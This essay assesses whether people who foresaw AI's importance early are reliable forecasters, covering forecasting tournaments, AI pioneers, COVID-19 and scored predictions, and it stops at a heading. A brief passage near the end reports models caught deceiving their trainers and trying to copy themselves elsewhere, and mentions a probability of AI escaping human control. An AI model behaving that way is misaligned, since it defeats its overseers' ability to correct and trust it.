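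Pessimism about long-range forecasting can be taken too far. In 2007 it would have been a reason to ignore everyone who said that AI would matter enormously, and those people turned out to be right. Some of them may have been lucky, but computing power had been growing fairly steadily for decades, and forecasters can use a trend like that. A question about the distant future is easier when a steady trend largely settles it than when the answer depends on accidents and political decisions. The importance of AI depended heavily on such a trend, but its danger also depends on what companies and governments decide to do.

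### Forecasting skill across topics and years

The best evidence for general judgment comes from a tournament that IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began in 2011. Five university teams competed to forecast world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, also a psychologist, helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of its volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date and whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria.

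The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened. Someone who gave a 75% chance to an event that occurred would score (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Guessing at random would have scored 0.53 on these questions, and the average volunteer scored 0.30.

Forecasters who did well at first kept doing well. Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average volunteer had answered only about 15 of them, and followed both groups through the remaining 174 questions. The groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart, which would have been very unlikely if the early differences had been luck. People who forecast one region well also tended to forecast other regions well, and the same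 was true of short and long questions and of different answer formats.

Other measures also show that forecasting skill persists. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) gives the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next as 0.65. At that correlation, a person who was two standard deviations better than average one year would be expected to be about 1.3 better the next, so luck would account for some, but less than half, of the original lead. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2%, kept that status from one year to the next. The organisers had put them into elite teams, and working in a team improves accuracy, so working with other strong forecasters may partly explain why they kept their status. But Mellers and colleagues left the elite teams out of their main analysis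 and still found consistent skill among the remaining forecasters.

This supports Matthews more than a complete sceptic about general judgment would expect. If someone in his community has a long record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, it is reasonable to expect them to do better than most people on the next question of the same sort.

The finding is narrow in scope, though. The questions were mostly about politics and economics, and they were open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. The forecasters also regularly received scores they could learn from. Practice seems to have mattered, since a test of abstract reasoning predicted accuracy about twice as well over the first 50 questions (a correlation of 0.22) as over the last 50 (0.10). Knowledge of politics predicted accuracy almost as well as reasoning ability did, so even this "general" skill was partly domain-specific. The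 volunteers' self-ratings as foxes or hedgehogs did not significantly predict their accuracy, which is a reason for caution about applying Tetlock's earlier finding to early believers.

Finding talent this way also takes far more evidence than early believers have supplied. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask them at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. Someone known for being early about AI has one impressive answer. Most such people have never taken part in a tournament, so nobody knows how they would have scored on a set of questions like that.

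### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such risks badly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and it is hard to find nearer events that stand in for the distant ones. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of them in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Over four stages, the participants answered 172 questions about the near and distant future and discussed their reasons with one another. The organisers rewarded them for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

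By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that, overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference small enough to be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly.

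On AI the two groups were not equal. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
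| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes the results about 65 times more probable on the experts' figures than on the superforecasters'. But the results weren't independent, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all of them, so they are much weaker evidence than 65 to 1. Counted as a single success, they favour the experts by a factor of two to four.

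*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier gap of this kind, in an experiment on AI test scores that the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. The superforecasters underestimated progress the most. By the second year the machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters kept guessing too low. This fits Kahneman and Klein, since the researchers got regular feedback in the field they worked in every day.

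The experts' lead on AI in FRI's tournament may, however, come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technological progress, not only from knowledge of the field. The experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, and there they were further from the truth. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters said $4.50 and the true cost was $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast progress would explain both the better forecasts on AI and the worse ones on climate. The same tendency may have influenced early believers in AI risk, many of whom were enthusiastic about several technologies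 at once.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

FRI also hoped to learn whether people who are accurate about the near future see long-run risks differently from others. If accurate forecasters were more worried about extinction, that would be a reason to worry more, and the reverse would be reassuring. The researchers divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that near-term accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence about whose longer-term risk assessments are most credible".

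A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a smaller one. The 38 questions also covered bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and accuracy about carbon capture may be unrelated to accuracy about AI risk. A test that used only the AI questions might give a different result, but it would be very noisy because there are so few of them.

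The two camps may also have made similar predictions about the next few years, in which case near-term evidence could not show which camp is right. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people who considered AI very dangerous gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Experts and superforecasters were rewarded for sharing their best arguments, but after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassing feedback.

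The worried participants may have given ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones without reasoning badly, since someone who expects the danger to come from much more capable systems in the 2040s has no reason to expect anything unusual by 2025. But success on short-range questions can't show that their long-range forecasts are right. Sceptics have the same problem, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, which gives little support to their low estimates of extinction risk.

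Some people may also be more inclined to worry about risks in general. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that people who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others. So what carries over from one question to another may be temperament, unrelated to accuracy.

In a smaller follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all of them experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Some of the original tournament's questions also resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom, one of the best-known early believers in AI risk,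 will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts thought this 9% likely and superforecasters 1%.

### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

For much of their careers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun worked on neural networks while most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules. They continued through a period of little progress from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. In 2012 Hinton co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, an image-recognition system that set off the present AI boom. All three were unusually early and right about neural networks, but they disagree about the risk from AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that it could threaten humanity's existence, while LeCun is firmly unconvinced.

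The success Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared in deep learning can't settle which of them is right about AI risk. If it makes Hinton more credible about risk, it makes LeCun more credible by about the same amount, and they contradict each other. Siding with the majority, Hinton and Bengio, adds little. Suppose each of the three were independently right about such questions 60% of the time. The odds that Hinton and Bengio are right would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 3 to 2. That is a 60% chance, the same as from consulting only one of the three. Their opinions aren't fully independent either, since LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's group and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs.

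*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, describes a friend who dismissed worries about AI until he heard Hinton's warnings. The essay argues that the friend moved too far. It recommends giving each of the three pioneers it discusses more weight than most other sources, but less than a leading expert in a field such as climate science, because nobody has shown much ability to predict the course of AI. The friend's change of mind also depended on which pioneer he heard first, since the same deference to LeCun would have confirmed his doubts.

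The essay also argues that the pioneers were partly right for the wrong reasons. They chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons, but the networks probably succeed for mathematical reasons that have little to do with biology. A commenter objected that they had copied the brain because it is so capable, and had found something capable, which doesn't sound like an accident. Hinton began to worry about AI only after he became less attached to the comparison with the brain, which had served him for decades. In 2022 he was developing a learning method closer to what a brain might do, and he came to think that the standard method, backpropagation, was better than anything modeled on biology.

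Critics of the early believers in AI risk used to say that hardly any modern machine learning expert shared their fears. That stopped being true when Hinton and Bengio, two pioneers of the field, spoke up. There is now one less reason to dismiss the subject, but the size of the risk is as uncertain as before.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Hinton told an audience in Toronto that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would be better at their job within five years, or perhaps ten. As of October 2026, the ten years are nearly over. Regulators have cleared hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, and on some narrow tasks the software does as well as specialists. But radiologists still do the work, and in 2025 American hospitals were struggling to recruit enough of them. That year Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had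 meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's defence is partly reasonable. He understood earlier than almost anyone that neural networks would become very good at recognising patterns in images. His mistake was to predict the future of the profession from the abilities of the software. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take legal responsibility for the result, and hospitals change slowly. A radiologist or a hospital manager might have seen these obstacles more easily than he did. His expertise was fractionated in Kahneman and Klein's sense, like that of the analyst who understands a company but not its share price.

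Anyone who had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. The failed forecast is also limited evidence about his warnings of catastrophe. He overestimated how quickly AI would change the world outside the laboratory, and AI would face some of the same obstacles if it were soon to overpower humanity. However, neither one error nor one success is a full record, and hospitals have safeguards that might not slow down a hostile system.

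### COVID-19 as a second success

If the people who were early about AI had also been early about something unrelated, that would be better evidence of general judgment. Defenders of the rationalist community, which grew up online around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well, say this happened with COVID-19. Some consider the community's performance in early 2020 the most convincing sign that its habits of thought work.

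The dates support part of the claim. China sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020. Four days later, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many rationalists read, warned that the outbreak could become a deadly pandemic. By the end of February, users of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, were collecting advice on how to prepare. The World Health Organization did not call the outbreak a pandemic until 11 March, and most Western governments imposed restrictions around or after that date. A person who followed these forums would probably have stocked up on food and medicine a couple of weeks before their neighbours.

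Sceptics reply that how early the rationalists were depends on whom they are compared with. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated on 17 January that well over a thousand people in Wuhan had probably caught the virus, when the official count was in the dozens. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January. On 25 February an official at the US Centers for Disease Control told the public to expect the virus to spread in the United States. The rationalists were ahead of most politicians and journalists, but behind or level with the specialists, whose work they were reading. Listening to the right specialists early is a useful skill, but it is different from seeing what the specialists have missed, which early believers in AI risk claim to have done.

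Some of the advice was also wrong. One popular suggestion on LessWrong was to cover frequently touched surfaces with copper tape, because the virus dies faster on copper. It later became clear that people rarely catch COVID-19 from surfaces. Nobody could have been sure of that in February 2020, and the tape did no harm. But accounts that praise the community's foresight tend to leave out such mistakes, along with the members who said nothing or thought the danger was exaggerated.

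Professional superforecasters, who have the strongest credentials for general judgment, did badly on at least one question. On 20 February 2020, they gave only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases a month later, and there were. Scott Alexander pointed this out that April. He argued that most of the people who did well had thought a pandemic likely enough to prepare for, without confidently predicting one, while others waited for proof. They resemble the open-minded forecaster who gave ten striking ideas a 10% chance each.

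With both COVID-19 and AI progress, a quantity was growing exponentially from a small base, and most people assumed the growth would soon stop because the implied numbers seemed absurd. This may explain both the rationalists' successes and the superforecasters' failures. Being willing to extrapolate a growth curve even when the result seems ridiculous is a skill broader than expertise in one domain but narrower than general good judgment. That skill is a good reason to listen to rationalists about how fast AI will improve.

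Invented numbers can illustrate how much the second success adds. Suppose 60% of circles with good judgment would have been early about COVID-19, compared with 30% of circles that were equally clever and online but had ordinary judgment. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the chance that an early believer in AI is a good judge from 34%, as in the earlier example, to 51%.

That calculation assumes that the two successes are independent, which they may not be. A person who raises the alarm whenever something grows quickly would have been right about the importance of AI and about COVID-19 without being good at judging which alarms to believe. Outbreaks that turned out less severe or widespread than feared can help distinguish such a person from a good judge. Swine flu in 2009 killed far fewer people than the first reports suggested, and the Ebola epidemic of 2014 did not spread widely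 outside West Africa. What the same people wrote about those outbreaks at the time would reveal more about their judgment than another account of what they said about COVID-19 in February 2020.

People who warned early about COVID-19 could also draw on past outbreaks, including SARS in 2003 and a century of influenza. By late January anyone could compare the new virus with those and roughly estimate how bad it might get. A person estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction has no earlier cases for comparison, so even a flawless record on pandemics would be weak evidence that their estimate is accurate.

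## How the later forecasts of early believers turned out

If early believers have reliable judgment, they should also have done well on later questions about AI. Matthews thinks their community has. He calls the forecasts that Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made for 2025 "very, very accurate", and says most of what Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 came true. All three attached dates and numbers to their forecasts, so anyone can check them. Other people's expectations at the time matter as much as accuracy, because a correct forecast that nearly everyone shared isn't evidence of better judgment.

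### The forecasts for 2025

Cotra and Wildeford both answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), it was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* ranks Cotra third and Wildeford fourteenth. The middle forecast of the whole group did well on tests of AI ability and badly on money:

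| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts set the baseline of 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
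| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3 that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Respondents who answered afterwards had an easier task because they already knew about the largest jump.

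Cotra answered on 13 December, about a week too early to know. She later went through all her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, so hers is one of the few complete lists available. She had overestimated progress on nearly every test except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, a little over half the true figure. She had heard that the survey's starting figure was too low, and that the three companies were earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Applying her growth rate to that figure gives about $24 billion, still a fifth too low. Matthews acknowledges the revenue error, but "very, very accurate" is generous.

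The ranking also doesn't show what Matthews needs it to. The AI Digest found its respondents mostly through its own newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Cotra's third place is good evidence that she forecasts better than most people who share her worries, but weak evidence about whether worried people forecast better than everyone else.

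Within the group, people who expected those machines by 2030 were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate than people who expected them later. Epoch AI suspects that the respondents were more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else. If so, outsiders would probably have underestimated revenue by even more, but nobody asked a comparable group of outsiders the same questions.

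### Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay

Aschenbrenner had recently left an OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman AI when he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. Matthews says Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, compared with an actual pace of $650–700 billion. The essay's table, in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, gives about $500 billion for worldwide AI investment, which Aschenbrenner calls a rough calculation.

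The actual figure depends on what one counts. IEEE ComSoc's *Big Tech AI spending binge results in massive job cuts!* cites a projection of $674 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. That total includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out every other company. A Goldman Sachs model based on expected chip sales implies $765 billion for AI alone, which would make Aschenbrenner's forecast about a third too low.

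Aschenbrenner was not far ahead of the industry. He pointed out that a forecast by the chipmaker AMD implied more than $700 billion of AI spending in 2027, though he thought AMD was much less convinced than he was that human-level AI was near. Spending seems to have reached that figure a year early. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits him with real foresight but thinks that anyone who read specialist chip analysis and AMD's investor presentations could have worked out most of his predictions.

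Aschenbrenner overestimated AI revenue. He thought a company like Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. In *How did Leopold do?* (2026), Jamie Harris, who had the AI model Claude do most of the checking, gave $60 billion as the best figure in March. In August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annual rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Cotra expected too little revenue, so the two forecasters Matthews praises didn't share a bias that a reader could correct for.

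Dubach's audit, which runs to May 2026, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology mostly held up, including his predictions that models would gain a great deal from thinking longer before answering and that electricity would limit the building of data centres. His political forecasts mostly failed. He expected the US government to take over the leading AI laboratories, democracies to form a coalition, and export controls on chips to tighten. Instead the laboratories stayed private, no coalition formed, and the government loosened the controls. Some of his deadlines fall in 2028 or later, so these results could still change. Dubach attributes the difference to computing power and spending following steady trends, while politics depends on elections and personalities.

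A second review, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight of his predictions and finds three on track, one wrong and four undecided. The undecided ones include his most famous claim, that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The wrong one is that freely available models would fall far behind the leading companies' private ones. By mid-2026 the best freely available models were only three to six months behind, though one commenter thought that gap was large enough to make the miss less clear. The scorecard warns that because concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, such lists favor numbers over strategic claims that may matter more.

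### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo, Collier (2026) calls his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a better guide because it grades every prediction for 2022 to 2024, not just the successful ones. Of 35 predictions, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. (The post's summary gives 8 and 6 for the last two categories, which would make the total 33.) His accuracy fell as he looked further ahead, from 7 of 9 completely right for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

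This is impressive for a story written when most people had never used a chatbot that worked. But only one person graded the predictions, and they did not rate their difficulty. Some of the 19 may have seemed obvious in 2021 to anyone who followed the field closely, as the next generation of models often does, so other insiders might have got them right too.

Kokotajlo and several colleagues published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI learns to automate all coding and then becomes superintelligent, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), they estimated that progress in the roughly nine months after publication had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model reached 74.5%. They had expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June, and it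 reached that value in October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above their forecast of $18 billion.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, which gave them a reason to be generous, but they published the lower of two totals, 65%. Counting each prediction equally gives an average of 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they considered a poorer guide to progress than what AI can do. One of them later wrote on the blog Second Thoughts, which had discussed the grades, that OpenAI's valuation was about back on trend and its revenue further ahead, so the total would now be higher than 65%.

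Another of their grades depends on which prediction is graded. They published a graph of how quickly the length of coding tasks that AI can complete would grow, but the graph contained an error. Progress was 66% as fast as the published graph predicted, and 104% as fast as their model predicted without the error. The second figure is a fairer test of their reasoning, but the first measures the forecast that readers saw in April 2025.

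During 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed their dates back. By early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Cotra then made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast AI would progress. In January 2026 she listed five tasks she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five it probably wouldn't. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her scores for all ten as of 13 August. AI had already finished a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had arguably done publishable mathematical research, which she had given only a 20% chance, but was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests. She estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Within weeks of making her forecasts about software, she called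 them "much too conservative" (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She also noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier than average for AI.

### Missed dates

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. Even at Anthropic, which had strong reasons to use AI heavily, the share was apparently still below 90% about eight months after the end of his six-month window. Most other companies were presumably further behind. But the same report put Claude's share in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who dismissed his forecast would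 have been more wrong than he was.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made one of the oldest dated forecasts that is still open. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the likeliest year for roughly human-level AI, and that 2028 was his average. Researchers surveyed soon afterwards by Bostrom and a colleague typically gave an even chance of such AI by 2040 to 2050. The year 2025 has passed without agreement that such AI exists, but informed opinion has moved toward Legg's forecast. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a fully general one. This shift is a good sign for Legg, but it is only a change in opinion, and 2032 would make his average four years too early.

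Some errors made AI look further away than it was. In 2020 Cotra published an influential model that used the computing power transformative AI would need to estimate when it would arrive. According to Scott Alexander's review of the model, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. She had said that she was least certain about this number, which came mainly from one study of an easy task.

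### The sceptics' record

The writer Ed Zitron has argued for years that the AI boom is a bubble and that the technology has stopped improving. In 2026, Luu reviewed Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* because Zitron was the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. To avoid choosing only the embarrassing predictions, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list without favouring those that had proved right or wrong, then read the original posts. He left out claims that could hardly fail, such as Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money.

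Luu concluded that Zitron was wrong on "roughly everything". In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini reached 750 million. He saw no realistic buyer for Cursor, which makes a coding tool, but it sold for $60 billion. In December 2024 he wrote that AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year. Luu compares Zitron with Kurzweil, who kept predicting extremely fast progress after his earlier predictions had failed, and adds that Zitron later made fewer dated predictions, which makes his record harder to assess.

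Luu admits that his review almost certainly contains errors. The larger problem is that Zitron is too easy a comparison. Luu chose him because he is famous, and Luu himself says that a commentator can become famous by being angry and certain. Comparing the best forecasters in one camp with the loudest commentator in the other exaggerates the difference between the camps. A fairer comparison would be with sceptics who give probabilities. Ege Erdil, for example, has argued that transformative AI is decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect AI's test scores to rise quickly, if they think the tests are a poor guide to real work. Such a person could have done very well in the AI Digest's survey.

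AI researchers as a group have also underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. In a similar survey a year later, the date was 2047. The systems released between the surveys evidently surprised these researchers, but surprised early believers less.

### How large the advantage is

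The table compares what people in or near the community predicted with what happened. A ratio above 1 means that they expected too little.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Actual divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra: annual revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $17 billion | $30.5 billion | 1.8 |
| Aschenbrenner: AI investment in 2026 | $500 billion | about $765 billion | 1.5 |
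| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion | 1.1 |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace in 2025 | 100% | about 65% | 0.65 |
| Aschenbrenner: one company's annual AI revenue rate, mid-2026 | $100 billion | about $65 billion | 0.65 |

All of the forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual values, some too high and others too low. That is good accuracy for quantities that can triple in a year. Anyone who expected AI to stall in 2024 was off by far more.

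Early believers' advantage over people who simply extend trends is much less clear. In late 2024, someone who knew the correct starting figure for revenue and tripled it would have forecast about $19 billion, closer than both Cotra's forecast and the survey's median. Some respondents underestimated progress on Cybench because they judged the problems hard and ignored the existing trend. The closest thing to a direct comparison is the 2022 tournament, in which AI experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, though not all of those experts were early believers. It seems reasonable to give the community's forecasts of the pace of AI over the next year or two perhaps two or three times the weight of a generally good forecaster's, but hardly more than a careful trend line's.

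### Who belongs to the group

Legg was plainly early as an individual, but several of the others were not. Aschenbrenner was still at school when Matthews attended the conference in 2015, and Matthews describes Cotra and Wildeford only as having come "out of the broad EA/AI risk milieu". Their successes are therefore evidence that the early believers built a community that attracted or trained good forecasters, not that people who saw AI coming in 2007 have good judgment.

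That is some evidence in their favor. A chess teacher whose pupils win tournaments probably knows a lot about chess, but the pupils' wins aren't a good reason to bet on the teacher's own games. Similarly, Cotra's skill at predicting test scores isn't a good reason to adopt Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's probability of catastrophe.

It is also unclear who counts as a member of the group, so people can leave wrong forecasts out of its record. *2025 in AI predictions* lists forecasts from all kinds of people, including the programmer Victor Taelin, who wrote that human-level AI would more likely than not come in 2026. If he is wrong, admirers can say that he was never part of the community. The problem is harder when forecasters who disagree both clearly belong. Anthropic predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*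 put the chance of that at around 6%. Anyone who waits and then credits the community with whichever forecast turns out right will conclude that it is never wrong. The AI Digest's survey avoids this because its 421 participants signed up before anyone knew the answers, and its median is a better measure of the community than the forecasts of its two best-known names.

### Forecasts about danger

Almost everything above concerns what AI can do, what it earns or what companies spend on it. The survey question closest to the subject of danger was whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion. So even this worried group underestimated how soon AI might help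 an amateur make a biological weapon. But the ratings describe what a model could help someone do, not whether anyone will be harmed.

The people Matthews praises have a mixed record on the control of AI. Aschenbrenner was optimistic that engineers would solve the alignment problem, partly because he thought trained systems usually end up doing what people meant. Dubach thinks this part of the essay has held up worst, because researchers have since caught models deceiving their trainers and trying to copy themselves elsewhere. More pessimistic early believers were closer to the truth about this.

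Forecasts of catastrophe itself will stay almost impossible to score. For 2026, Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that AI systems would escape human control so thoroughly that even the US military could not recover it. If a sceptic had said 0.01%, a year without such an escape would be only 1.005 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under hers. If both gave the same figures every year, it would take about 140 years without an escape for the evidence to favour the sceptic by two to one.

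## Recognizing a problem and knowing what to do about it

Early believers in AI risk have forecast the pace of AI somewhat better than most people, but a person can foresee a problem and still recommend the wrong response. Spotting a danger that others dismiss mostly takes openness to strange conclusions and a willingness to look foolish for years. Dealing with the danger takes technical skill, feedback that shows whether a remedy works, and a sense of how competitors, governments and colleagues will react. Many people who are open to strange ideas lack the technical skill or the sense of how others will react.

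Ngo illustrated the gap with an invented version of Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts, long before others, that computing power will drive progress in AI. He bases this prediction on the view that everything is determined and individuals are powerless to change the future. He may have no idea which policies make any difference, so Ngo would not want to put many resources behind his advice. Another participant in the discussion answered that such a man would do no harm, because he would have no preference among policies and so would not affect anyone's decisions. That is fair, but it makes the example milder than real cases, in which somebody who is right about computing power can do a great deal of harm with a confident, mistaken plan.

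### Semmelweis and the midwives' clinic

The Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis is the usual example of someone who was right too early, and he found a remedy as well as a problem. In 1846 he worked in the maternity department of the Vienna General Hospital, where many mothers died of childbed fever, an infection that follows birth. From 1839, one of the department's two clinics taught only medical students and the other only midwives, according to the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis' studies of death in childbirth*. The students also dissected corpses. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers in their clinic died, compared with fewer than 3% in the midwives' clinic.

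According to the history *Childbed Fever*, Semmelweis realised in May 1847 that doctors and students were probably infecting mothers with decaying tissue from the morgue. He made everyone in his clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths fell from 18.3% of mothers in April to 2.2% in June, and later to about 1%.

Semmelweis had almost ideal feedback. Several hundred women gave birth in his clinic each month, those who caught the fever usually died within days or weeks, and the midwives' clinic, where nobody came straight from a dissection, gave him a comparison. He was partly wrong about the cause, since he blamed decaying matter in general and didn't know about the bacteria in it, but he could still judge the remedy by counting deaths.

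Semmelweis was much worse at persuading people. According to The New York Review of Books, he did not write up his findings at the time, for reasons historians still dispute, and left colleagues and friends to spread the news. One of them told a London medical society that the real cause was the "uncleanliness of medical men and students", which was true but unlikely to persuade doctors. Semmelweis published his own book more than a decade later, then wrote open letters accusing his opponents of murder. Carl Braun, who later held his post, rejected his theory but seems to have kept some of his precautions. Even Semmelweis acknowledged that Braun told students not to examine women while their hands still smelled of corpses.

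In 1848 a sensible doctor would have copied Semmelweis's hand-washing and ignored his ideas about how to campaign for it. Semmelweis could compare the death rate in his clinic with the rate in the midwives' clinic. Early believers in AI risk have no similar comparison for their largest recommendations. Researchers can test now whether a change in training makes a model lie less often, but nobody can compare a world that paused AI development with one that didn't.

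### The charge that early believers sped AI up

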